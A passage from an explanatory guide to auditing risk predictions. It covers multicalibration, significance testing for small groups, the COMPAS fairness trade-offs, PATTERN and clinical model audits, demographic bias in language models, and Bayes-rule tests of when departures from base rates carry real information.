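| Everyone | 4,000 | 400 | 400 | 1.0 |

The overall average is exactly right, but the model predicts 40 cases too few among women and 40 too many among men.

### Calibration in one group and in many

*Subgroup calibration* is calibration within a named group. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, give a formal definition. For a group S and a stated probability v, write S_v for the members of S to whom the model gives v. The model is calibrated in S to within a tolerance α if, for every v,

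|average of p over S_v − v| ≤ α

where p is each person's correct probability. The definition lets the auditor leave out up to a share α of the group, so a few people with unusual scores can't decide the result. In practice, an auditor uses the share of S_v who had the outcome in place of the average of p.

A model's probabilities can be calibrated for a group and still be unfair to some of its members. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a lender that sees little profit in a poor community and assigns everyone there the same low probability of repaying. If that probability matches the community's average repayment rate, it is calibrated for the community, but residents who would very probably repay can't get loans.

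*Multicalibration* requires probabilities to be calibrated for every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap, and they don't have to involve race or sex. A collection might include every group you can define with up to four facts about a person. If the creditworthy residents are one of those groups, the lender's probabilities must be calibrated for them too.

### Finding and correcting the gaps

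Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that makes a model multicalibrated:

1. Take a group from the collection and a narrow range of stated probabilities, and find the people who are in both.
2. Compare their average stated probability with the share of them who had the outcome.
3. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, shift all their probabilities by the size of the gap, keeping them between 0% and 100%.
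4. Repeat until no large enough set of people has such a gap.

Suppose the 4,000 patients include 1,000 older women, of whom 16% fall ill, 1,000 younger women (8%), 1,000 older men (12%) and 1,000 younger men (4%). The collection contains four groups: women, men, older people and younger people. The algorithm starts with 10% for everyone and makes six corrections:

| People corrected | Old probability | New probability | Fall in total squared error |
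|---|---|---|---|
| Women at 10% | 10% | 12% | 0.8 |
| Men at 10% | 10% | 8% | 0.8 |
| Older people at 12% | 12% | 16% | 1.6 |
| Older people at 8% | 8% | 12% | 1.6 |
| Younger people at 8% | 8% | 4% | 1.6 |
| Younger people at 12% | 12% | 8% | 1.6 |

Everyone now has the right probability for their age and sex, although "older women" wasn't one of the listed groups. The algorithm separated them because they were the only older people assigned a probability of 12%. It won't always separate such combinations, so an auditor who cares about older women should list them as a group.

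The last column shows why the process must stop. It measures squared error against the correct probabilities, which started at 8.0 in total and ended at 0. If a correction moves m people by a gap d, the total falls by

Σ(p − x)² − Σ(p − x − d)² = 2d · Σ(p − x) − m · d² = m · d²

where x is the old probability. The last step holds because d is the average of p − x, so Σ(p − x) = m · d. Squared error can't go below zero, which limits the number of corrections. If every corrected set contains at least 1% of the population and has a gap of at least 5 points, each correction lowers the average squared error by at least 0.01 × 0.05², or 0.000025. A model that starts at 50% for everyone has an average squared error of at most 0.25, so it needs at most 10,000 corrections, however many groups are in the collection.

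Because each correction reduces squared error, multicalibration sacrifices almost no accuracy. With real data, though, the algorithm works from a sample and may adjust for a gap that is only due to chance. The sample size that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove sufficient grows slowly with the number of groups. Increasing the number of groups from 100 to 10,000 roughly doubles it, while halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45.

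### Small groups and many tests

Suppose a model gives a 3% risk to each of 200 people in a group, and 3% is correct. The expected number of events is six, but by chance the count will fall anywhere from two to eleven about 96% of the time, which is an observed rate of 1% to 5.5%. If the true rate were 6%, double the stated one, the count would still be eleven or lower nearly half the time, and in those cases an auditor would miss the error.

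Testing many groups can make a model look wrong for some of them when it isn't. If an auditor tests 100 groups at the 5% level and the model is right about all of them, about five will fail by luck. If the groups don't overlap, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%. Estimates of multicalibration error can mislead in a similar way. Dai and colleagues found that they were above zero even for the exact probabilities in ProbabilityBench.

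The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of 100 groups is tested at 0.05%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it makes small groups almost impossible to test. The group of 200 would need at least 17 events, nearly three times the expected number, to show that 3% was too low. If the true rate were 6%, the group would have that many events only about one time in ten. Even zero events would not show that 3% was too high.

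This is another reason for an auditor to choose a short list of groups in advance. For each group, the report should give the number of events and an interval, so that readers don't mistake "no significant gap" for "no gap".

### Searching for weak groups

An auditor who doesn't know which groups a model gets wrong can use a program to search for them. A common approach is to split the cases in half, train a second model on the first half to predict the audited model's errors, and test the worst group it finds on the second half. The test is fair no matter how many groups the program tried, because the search didn't use the second half.

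Splitting the data wastes cases when each one is expensive to check. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets the auditor choose each new case after seeing the earlier results and stop at any time. Ordinary significance tests don't allow this, because someone who recalculates after every case will eventually get a "significant" result even if nothing is wrong.

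The method works like a series of bets. Suppose an AI should answer at least 80% of questions correctly in every sizeable group, and an auditor suspects that it gets only 60% right in one of them. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.4/0.2, or 2, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If the AI is right exactly 80% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to profit. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, even if the auditor switches between groups. Nine wrong answers out of 20 would bring the stake to 21.6, enough to reject the claim that the AI meets its target in every group.

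Zhou and colleagues report that their tests sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations, but rare outcomes take more observations to test. If the stated probability is 3% and the auditor bets on 6%, each event doubles the stake and each non-event lowers it by about 3%. If 6% is correct, the stake would take roughly 250 cases to reach 20.

If a search finds no group for which a model's probabilities are wrong, how far the model can be trusted depends on how thorough the search was. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing such a search can show a model to be sound in every sizeable group, but only if there are enough cases and the auditor's strategy would eventually find any group where the model does poorly.

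An auditor who asks a model about 200 patients five times each gets 1,000 answers but still has only 200 outcomes. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for patterns in the errors that remain after a model's confidence has been recalibrated. The test similarly treats all the answers to one prompt as a single unit, because they often share the same mistake.

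### Why calibrated scores produce unequal errors

In 2016 ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The tool's developer and other researchers replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were correct, and two papers soon showed why both are usually true at once.

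Suppose a tool gives everyone either 60%, which counts as high-risk, or 20%, which counts as low-risk. It is perfectly calibrated in two groups with different base rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Given 60% | 500 people, 300 reoffend | 250 people, 150 reoffend |
| Given 20% | 500 people, 100 reoffend | 750 people, 150 reoffend |
| Base rate | 40% | 30% |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
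| Reoffenders rated low-risk | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

The *false positive rate*, the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk, is more than twice as high in group A. The *false negative rate*, the share of reoffenders rated low-risk, is twice as high in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that connects these rates:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

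If two groups have different base rates of reoffending but the same false negative rate and the same positive predictive value (PPV, the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend), their false positive rates must differ. In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With a PPV of 60% in both groups and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

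*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result without using a high-risk cutoff. Its three conditions are calibration in each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. A tool can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or it predicts perfectly.

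The reason is short. Let x be the average score of reoffenders in a group and y the average score of non-reoffenders. Calibration makes the group's average score equal its base rate, so p · x + (1 − p) · y = p, which rearranges to

p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is the same, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that predictions can come close to all three properties only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

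### Which property should count?

The case for equal error rates is strongest when a high score leads to punishment. If judges in the example added 12 months to the sentence of everyone rated high-risk, people who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 4.0 extra months in group A and 1.7 in group B. Chouldechova found that differences in criminal history did not fully explain the gap in the COMPAS data. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and severity of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

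Defenders of calibration reply that error rates group people by their outcomes, which nobody knew when the predictions were made. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain for each of ten days in one city and 20% in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts could hardly be better, but the first city's mayor could complain that its sunny days were given a higher chance of rain than the other city's. The forecaster could not have treated those days differently, because nothing distinguished them in advance from the city's rainy days.

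Forcing the error rates to match also has drawbacks. Chouldechova calculated that, if PPV were kept equal, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate would mean rating about 70% of Black reoffenders low-risk. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be better to let PPV differ, for example by using a different cutoff for each group. But the law may forbid this, as it forbids some uses of group rates in insurance and pensions.

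In lending, a false positive means refusing someone who would have repaid. If past discrimination has kept a group's incomes low, even accurate probabilities will lead to more of these refusals in that group, and a lender or regulator may decide to offset this. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that such corrections are sometimes justified. But with a looser cutoff, lenders also approve more people who will default, which can leave those borrowers with debts and damaged credit records.

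The two sides are partly answering different questions. Calibration concerns whether the probabilities are accurate, while error rates also depend on what a court or bank does with them. A base-rate audit should therefore treat a calibration gap as an error in the model, and report unequal error rates as a consequence of using it. The effect of an error also depends on how the score is used. Some risk scores direct people towards support, so a false positive gives someone help they didn't need. Better information can ease the conflict, because false positives and false negatives both become rarer as predictions approach certainty.

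### PATTERN, malnutrition and heart disease

Every year, the US Justice Department has to revalidate PATTERN, the tool that scores federal prisoners' risk of reoffending. Prisoners rated minimum or low risk can earn 15 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of approved activities, while other eligible prisoners earn 10. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people released in the 2019 fiscal year. Within three years, 46.8% of the men and 31.4% of the women were rearrested or returned to federal custody.

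PATTERN uses separate formulas for men and women. A forecast that gave everyone the overall rate of 44.8% would be right on average, but it would overstate women's risk by 13.4 percentage points and understate men's by 2.0. The error for men is smaller because they made up 87% of the sample.

PATTERN, which scores federal prisoners' risk of reoffending, ranked people fairly well, with AUCs from 0.745 to 0.776. But on its general tools, Black, Hispanic and Asian people reoffended less often than white people with the same score. On some of its tools for violent reoffending, the National Institute of Justice found that Black people and Native American men reoffended more often than white people with the same score. Because PATTERN produces points instead of percentages, these results show that the same score means different risks in different groups, but they don't show the correct probability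 for any group. The Justice Department has since changed the cutoffs between risk levels, which reduced the racial impact, but the 2024 review still found the differences.

Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, checked a tool that five New York hospitals used to decide which patients a dietitian should see. They compared its probabilities with dietitians' assessments of nearly 50,000 patients, about 24% of whom had malnutrition. The average gap between predicted and observed risk varied by group:

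| Group | Average gap | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 24 points | 1.42 |
| Men | 15 points | 1.40 |
| White patients | 20 points | 1.29 |
| Black patients | 17 points | 1.43 |

The tool overstated risk in all four groups, and the size of the error differed three times as much between women and men as between white and Black patients. Overall, it overstated risk by 19 points, so comparing groups only with each other would have missed most of the error. Its AUC was 0.81, but its Brier score was 0.26, worse than the 0.18 from giving every patient the base rate.

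Liou and colleagues also found that calibration was broadly similar across the hospitals, although the overstatement was larger at the tertiary hospitals, which provide specialist care. It was also larger for patients with commercial insurance than for those on public programmes. Insurance type may reflect differences in income and general health, so this doesn't show that it caused the error.

Heart-risk formulas raise the question of whether a model should use race at all. The Pooled Cohort Equations, which US cardiology organisations introduced in 2013, estimate the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke with separate formulas for Black and white men and women. For a 55-year-old man who doesn't smoke or have diabetes, with a total cholesterol of 213, an HDL ("good") cholesterol of 50 and an untreated systolic blood pressure of 120, the equations give a risk of 5.3% if he is white and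 6.1% if he is Black. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, released in 2023, leave out race, add kidney function and can include a measure of neighbourhood deprivation.

Auditors still need to check PREVENT separately for each racial group. If the 0.8-point difference is real, a formula without race will understate one man's risk and overstate the other's, as the insurance model that ignored sex did. But if deprivation explains the difference, a formula that includes deprivation could be accurate for both men, and would also work better for people who are neither Black nor white. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) offers hospital leaders criteria for deciding when a model should keep race or ancestry as a variable.

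### Changing one word about the patient

An auditor can change a single demographic word in a description given to a language model and see whether the answer changes. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,000 hospital notes about patients with anxiety, asking OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small and now old open model, whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model answered "yes" 3.6 percentage points more often when the prompt called the patient female instead of male, and 4.3 points more often for Black patients than for white patients.

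A shift like this is not necessarily an error. Ahsan and colleagues cite research in which depression was more common among women and among Black adults. But those rates describe adults in general, and the model already knew that these patients had anxiety and had been in hospital. The right comparison is

rate among women with such notes − rate among men with such notes

The study doesn't report the difference in recorded outcomes, so we can't tell whether 3.6 points is too much, too little or about right. The model gave yes-or-no answers, and a small change in an underlying probability can flip many of those answers or none. To settle the question, an auditor would ask the model for percentages and compare the average shift with the difference in recorded outcomes.

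A model can also be wrong when it gives the same probability for groups with different base rates. Tay-Sachs disease, an inherited disorder, is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A model that gave the same risk for people with and without that ancestry would be badly miscalibrated for at least one of the groups.

A patient's race or sex may also affect a model's answer when the notes don't state either. Ahsan and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to represent a Black or a white patient, without naming a race in the notes. The gap between the two was 8.3 points, but it varied widely across four wordings of the question. Testing only explicit words could therefore miss part of a model's response to race.

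Models can also exaggerate a real difference. Ahsan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 wrote example patients with rheumatoid arthritis and made 97% of them female, when the real share is about 66%. If 1% of adults have the disease and half of adults are women, the real share implies a risk of 1.3% for women and 0.7% for men, while GPT-4's share implies 1.9% and 0.06%. Both pairs average 1%, so checking only the overall rate would not reveal the error. But as with the simulated depression patients, a model can give the right rates when asked and still write unrepresentative patients, so an auditor should also ask it for each sex's risk directly.

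### When the recorded outcome is biased

All these checks assume that the records measure the same thing in every group. Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in one group and 40% in the other. A model that states the resulting arrest rates, 30% and 20%, will be calibrated for arrest in both groups. But anyone who reads those numbers as the chance of reoffending will wrongly conclude that the first group reoffends more.

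Police leave so many crimes unsolved that auditors cannot ignore the difference between arrests and crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. In the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice's Continued Review* (2022), the American Civil Liberties Union argues that arrests are a more reliable measure of policing than of crime, and asks the Justice Department to base PATTERN on new convictions. In 2023 the Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, to develop a measure based on convictions.

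Using convictions would remove arrests that courts later reject, but it would still miss crimes that led to no arrest. If half of the arrests in each group ended in conviction, the conviction rates would be 15% and 10%, and the first group would still look 1.5 times as risky. PATTERN already overstates the risk of a new arrest or return to custody for Black people relative to white people. If police are also more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, PATTERN overstates their relative risk of actually reoffending by even more.

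Medical spending can mislead in the same way. Two groups may be equally ill, but one may spend less because its members find it harder to see a doctor. A model that correctly predicts each group's spending will then understate the lower-spending group's need for care. Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that a widely used US algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

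Multicalibration can't correct bias in the records, because it makes the model agree with those records in every group. An auditor can look for such bias by repeating the check with a second outcome measure that has different weaknesses, such as blood tests alongside diagnoses, or surveys of crime victims alongside arrests. If the model passes with one measure and fails with the other, the auditor needs to find out which measure is closer to the outcome the model was asked about before anyone adjusts the model.

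## When is a departure from the base rate information rather than error?

Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of having an illness that affects 2% of similar patients. The higher estimate may be right, because the patient's records may contain a strong warning sign. It is justified if the evidence is strong enough to raise the probability from 2% to 30%, and an auditor can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strong the evidence must be.

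### How strong must the evidence be?

Write O for the outcome and E for the evidence about the case. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the outcome in the light of the evidence:

P(O | E) = P(E | O) · P(O) / P(E)

The same rule gives the probability that the outcome does not happen. Dividing the first by the second removes P(E) and leaves the odds:

P(O | E) / P(not O | E) = [P(O) / P(not O)] × [P(E | O) / P(E | not O)]

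The first bracket is the base-rate odds. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as common the evidence is among people who have the outcome as among people who don't. If s is the stated probability and b is the base rate, we can solve for the ratio that the model's answer requires. This is the *implied likelihood ratio*:

implied ratio = [s / (1 − s)] / [b / (1 − b)]

For the patient, going from the 2% base rate to 30% multiplies the odds of illness by (0.30/0.70) / (0.02/0.98), or 21. Suppose 200 of 10,000 similar patients have the illness. If the scan is abnormal in 63% of those 200 and in 3% of the other 9,800, an abnormal scan is 21 times as common among the ill. Then 126 ill patients and 294 healthy ones have an abnormal scan, and 126 out of 420 is 30%.

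Few single findings are this informative. The positive test in the breast cancer screening example had a ratio of only 8.

Suppose the model cites two findings for the patient, with likelihood ratios of 3 and 2. If the findings are independent, meaning that neither changes the probability of the other among the ill or among the healthy, their ratios multiply to 6. The odds become 6/49, a probability of about 11%. A probability of 30% would require a combined ratio of 21, which is 3.5 times the ratio from the cited findings.

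The size of a gap in percentage points is a poor guide to how much evidence is needed to justify it. Moving from 40% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, but moving from 2% to 12% takes 6.7. For a departure below the base rate, the ratio is below 1. An error in the base rate also changes the ratio needed. If the patient's true base rate were 4% instead of 2%, the 30% estimate would need a ratio of about 10 instead of 21.

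### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios gives the wrong probability when the findings overlap. Suppose 2% of a lender's borrowers default, and a model raises one borrower's risk to 11% by multiplying the ratios for a missed credit-card payment (3) and a falling credit score (2). The missed payment occurs among 60% of defaulters and 20% of other borrowers, and the falling score among 60% and 30%. But missing a payment always lowers the score, so both findings occur together in 60% of defaulters and 20% of other borrowers, which is a combined ratio of 3, not 6. This raises the odds of default from 1:49 to 3:49, a probability of about 6%.

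The general rule for two findings, A and B, is

ratio for A and B = ratio for A × ratio for B among people who have A

If every borrower who missed a payment also had a drop in credit score, the drop adds no information once the missed payment is counted. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, and it should not change the probability further. Findings can also be more informative together than separately, as with two medicines that are dangerous only in combination.

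A model can also count a fact twice by adjusting for something the reference class already includes. In the earlier example of 1,000 small-business loans, 4% of all the loans defaulted, compared with 10% of the loans to new restaurants, so being a new restaurant multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7. If a model starts from the 10% and applies that factor again, it will arrive at 23%.

### The case for staying near the base rate

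In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing *clinical* prediction, in which an expert judges the case, with *actuarial* prediction, in which a formula combines recorded facts. About 20 studies had compared the two by then, and in all of them the formula did at least as well as the expert. By the 1996 edition there were 136 studies, according to Meehl's preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The clinician did better in no more than 5% of them, though in many the two methods were about equally good.

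In the 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that even a formula that gave every relevant fact the same weight could often beat expert judgment. One reason is that formulas treat identical cases identically and people don't. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine et al., 2023) cites research finding that Louisiana judges gave young offenders longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. Language models can be inconsistent too, and the ones tested by Yamin and colleagues gave answers that varied by about 10 points between runs.

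Another reason is that genuine exceptions are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases contain a decisive fact that a formula has missed. A forecaster spots all 10 but also sees exceptions in 99 of the 990 ordinary cases. Only about 9% of the forecaster's 109 departures from the formula are then justified. Someone who remembers only the 10 successes could believe that overriding the formula works well.

### Broken legs and unrecorded facts

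Meehl also gave the best-known argument for departing from a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knew this would lower the estimate. Lowering it to 1% requires a likelihood ratio of about 1/900, and a newly broken leg could plausibly be that informative. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to have affected the data behind it.

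The psychologist Gordon Allport argued, more radically, that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending. He is right if we know something else relevant about that delinquent. If we don't, his objection gives no reason to prefer another number, and someone who gave 80% for every such delinquent would be right on average.

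The broken-leg argument is stronger for language models than for older formulas because the models can read free text. In *Paging Dr. GPT*, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini read the discharge notes of heart patients and rate their risk of death from 1 to 100. They then added its ratings to a formula that used 70 recorded facts, such as test results. For some patients, the predicted risk jumped from very low to very high. The notes of those with the largest increases mentioned stopping treatment, palliative care or a refusal of invasive treatment. The largest decreases were mostly for patients whose major operations had gone well, such as the removal of a cancer that had spread. The original formula included these patients' serious diagnoses but not the success of their operations.

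Much of this information came from doctors. A decision to begin palliative care usually means that a doctor expects the patient to die, and that judgment reached the formula through the model. Combining doctors' judgment with a formula is consistent with Meehl's findings, because some of the formulas that were more accurate than clinicians used clinicians' own impressions as inputs.

### How often do overrides help?

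Most people who override a risk score do no better than the score. In a 2023 study of bail decisions, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and there were signs that they used relevant private information and reacted less to striking events. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found in 2018 that managers who more often overruled a job test hired employees who left sooner.

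These studies concern people, so we can't infer from them how often a language model's departures are right. But they show that individual forecasters can differ greatly from the average. An auditor should therefore test each model's departures separately, and in the field where people will use it.

### Testing departures over many cases

Suppose a lender has 10,000 loans in a class with a 4% default rate. A model gives them four different probabilities, and the lender waits to see which loans default:

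| Stated probability | Loans | Observed rate | Implied ratio | Ratio borne out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 | 2.5% | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 4% | 3,000 | 4% | 1 | 1 |
| 12% | 1,500 | 7% | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 500 | 10% | 10.3 | 2.7 |

The auditor first compares Brier scores. The model scores 0.0404, which is worse than the 0.0384 from stating the 4% base rate for every loan. A user who can't adjust the model's probabilities would do better with the base rate.

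But the model's departures contain information. Loans with higher stated probabilities defaulted more often, and replacing the four probabilities with the observed rates would lower the score to 0.0380. The departures were in the right direction but too large, as the last column shows. The biggest departures were the most exaggerated. A stated 30% required a ratio of 10.3, but the outcomes supported only 2.7.

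A regression can measure this across cases with different base rates:

logit(p) = a + b · logit(base rate) + c · logit(stated probability)

Here p is again the actual rate of the outcome, and logit is the logarithm of the odds. If a is 0, the other two coefficients have these meanings:

| b | c | What it means | Correct probability for the patient with a 2% base rate and a stated 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
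| 1 | 0 | The stated probability adds nothing to the base rate | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | The departures are twice as large as they should be, in log odds | 9% |
| 0 | 1 | The stated probability is right as it stands | 30% |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | The departures are too small | 66% |
| 1.3 | −0.3 | The departures point the wrong way | 0.8% |

If the interval for c excludes 0, the stated probability adds information to the base rate. If b is also clearly above 0, the model has given the base rate too little weight. When the stated probabilities rarely differ much from the base rate, b and c are hard to estimate separately.

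All 10,000 loans have the same base rate, so b drops out and c is the ordinary calibration slope, which is about 0.5 (95% interval 0.4 to 0.6). GPT-5.5 Thinking did better than this with the brain-haemorrhage patients, where its slopes of 0.81 to 0.97 suggest that most of the spread in its answers reflected real differences in outcomes.

When outcomes aren't available, the spread of a model's answers gives a hint about whether it can tell cases apart. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) compared 316 prediction tasks and found that models tended to rank cases better on tasks where their risk scores varied more. There were significant exceptions, and good ranking doesn't show that departures from the base rate are the right size. An auditor can use the spread to decide which tasks to test first.

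### The swap test

A regression can miss information if the auditor chooses the wrong form for the equation. Alur and colleagues designed a test that avoids this by comparing cases with the same recorded facts. They used it to find out whether emergency doctors knew more than the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts to estimate risk for patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The procedure works as follows:

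1. Pair up patients who are identical, or nearly so, on the recorded facts.
2. Count the errors in the experts' decisions.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two patients' decisions, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times. If the real decisions nearly always have fewer errors than the swapped ones, the experts know something that the recorded facts leave out.

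The data covered 3,617 patients, about 42% of whom needed urgent treatment, died within 30 days or came back to hospital after being sent home. A decision to admit a patient counted as a prediction that one of these things would happen. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions would change the number of errors. In 42 of those pairs, the doctors had admitted the patient who turned out to need it and sent the other home. In the other two, they had done the reverse. Guessing would have produced about 22 of each.

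Yet the doctors were less accurate than the score. They made the correct decision for 55% of patients. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct for 60% and would have caught almost as many of the patients who needed care. Comparing accuracy alone would have suggested that the doctors' judgment added no information to the score.

An auditor can test a language model this way by pairing cases that have the same base rate or risk score and swapping the model's probabilities between them. Matching cases on every recorded fact gets harder as the number of facts grows. Pairing on the risk score alone avoids this problem, but shows only that the model adds information to the score, not to all the facts behind it.

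### When the forecast changes the outcome

All these tests can mislead if people act on the forecasts. If a doctor treats a patient the model rated high-risk and prevents the illness, a correct warning will look like an error. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test ignores this possibility. This could have made the doctors in the study look better, since patients have to be in hospital to receive urgent treatment. Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is limited because other specialists decided on that treatment, and because patients wrongly sent home would often come back.

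*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) discusses a related problem in child welfare. Help from an agency can lower the recorded rate of harm, just as treatment lowers the death rate in a registry, so a correct estimate of a child's risk without help can look too high. The fair comparison is with similar children who received no help, provided the records contain everything that influenced both the agency's decision and the outcome.

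An auditor who has an AI write this analysis should spell out the comparison in the prompt. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for such problems. Without guidance, the five newest models allowed for the effect of past decisions in 78% of responses about employment, 23% about child welfare and 2% about healthcare. Some responses mentioned the problem but then ignored it in the code. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99–100% of responses got it right.

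### Do language models add to established scores?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that language models add predictive information to recorded facts, but the gain ranges from large to barely detectable. The results below are AUCs or C-indices. The C-index, a similar measure for survival data, is the chance that, of two patients, the one who died first had the higher predicted risk.

Anderson and colleagues found that adding GPT-4o mini's answers to risk formulas for heart patients raised the AUC by 0.04 to 0.06. They used data from 14,011 patients and tested the formulas on 30% of them. Each formula was used to pick the 2.5% of patients most likely to die within a year. Of those picked by the original formula, 58% died within the year, compared with 78% of those picked by the formula that included GPT's answers. The gain came from the model's reading of the notes rather than from fine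 distinctions in its numbers, since over 99% of its risk ratings took one of eight values.

*Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients* (Kiermeyer, Lenfers and colleagues, 2026) used the language model Llama 4 Scout to extract facts from clinical notes, such as whether a patient had trouble moving, and to rate the patient's condition and prospects. The main results compare the full system with cancer stage alone. For colon cancer, the score rose from 0.59 with stage alone to 0.70 with the full system, but a baseline of stage, age and sex already reached 0.66. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from age and sex, which any hospital records.

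Loeffler, Reitsam and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIPT*, illustrate double counting. They had Llama 3.3 read pathology reports for 613 patients with colorectal cancer and label each patient high-risk or low-risk. At any given time, the high-risk patients were dying at 2.8 times the rate of the others. But nearly every report gave the cancer's stage, and the labels had a moderate correlation with it (0.59). Once the formula included stage and other clinical facts, the labels added very little:

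| Study | Outcome | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Death within 1 year | 0.829 | 0.886 |
| Anderson and colleagues | Death within 90 days | 0.843 | 0.884 |
| Anderson and colleagues | Return to hospital within 90 days | 0.666 | 0.720 |
| Kiermeyer and colleagues | Survival, lung cancer | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kiermeyer and colleagues | Survival, colon cancer | 0.66 | 0.70 |
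| Loeffler and colleagues | Survival, colorectal cancer | 0.696 | 0.702 |
| Loeffler and colleagues | Survival without the cancer progressing | 0.688 | 0.701 |

Loeffler and colleagues tested three outcomes. Only progression showed a statistically significant gain (P = 0.026), and that gain would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for three tests.

New evidence can be useful even if it raises the AUC only slightly, because a good formula leaves little room for improvement. *From Sentiment to Signal* discusses a study of 27,477 intensive-care patients in which the tone of nurses' notes helped to predict death even after adjustment for severity. Adding tone to a severity score raised the AUC only from 0.809 to 0.819, and the paper calls it "almost entirely redundant". That is reasonable for a tool that has to rank all patients, but a few of the notes could still contain a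 rare, decisive fact that the score leaves out.

The name of a finding can also be misleading. Kiermeyer and colleagues had the model record whether each patient had "high-risk status". Among lung cancer patients with the same stage and other recorded facts, those labeled high-risk died at a rate about 29% lower than the others. The other facts probably already accounted for the higher risk. An auditor who assumed that "high-risk" had a ratio above 1 would have adjusted the probability in the wrong direction.

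There is less evidence outside medicine. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) reviews studies in which borrowers' descriptions of their loans, even short ones, improved default predictions. Those studies used earlier, smaller language models, and borrowers can now have a chatbot write the description. In law, the system built by Lera and colleagues gained only 3 percentage points of accuracy from everything beyond the basic facts of a case. Zhang and Coston cite a comparison by Mallari and colleagues in which language models generally underperformed at predicting reoffending.

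### Equally good models can disagree about one person

A model that passes all these tests may still be wrong about a particular person. Another model that passes them may give that person a different number, which computer scientists call *predictive multiplicity*. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes a comparison of three established formulas for heart-disease risk. Guidelines recommended aspirin for people at high risk and not for those at low risk. For at least 60% of the people who might have received aspirin, the recommendation depended on which formula the doctor used.

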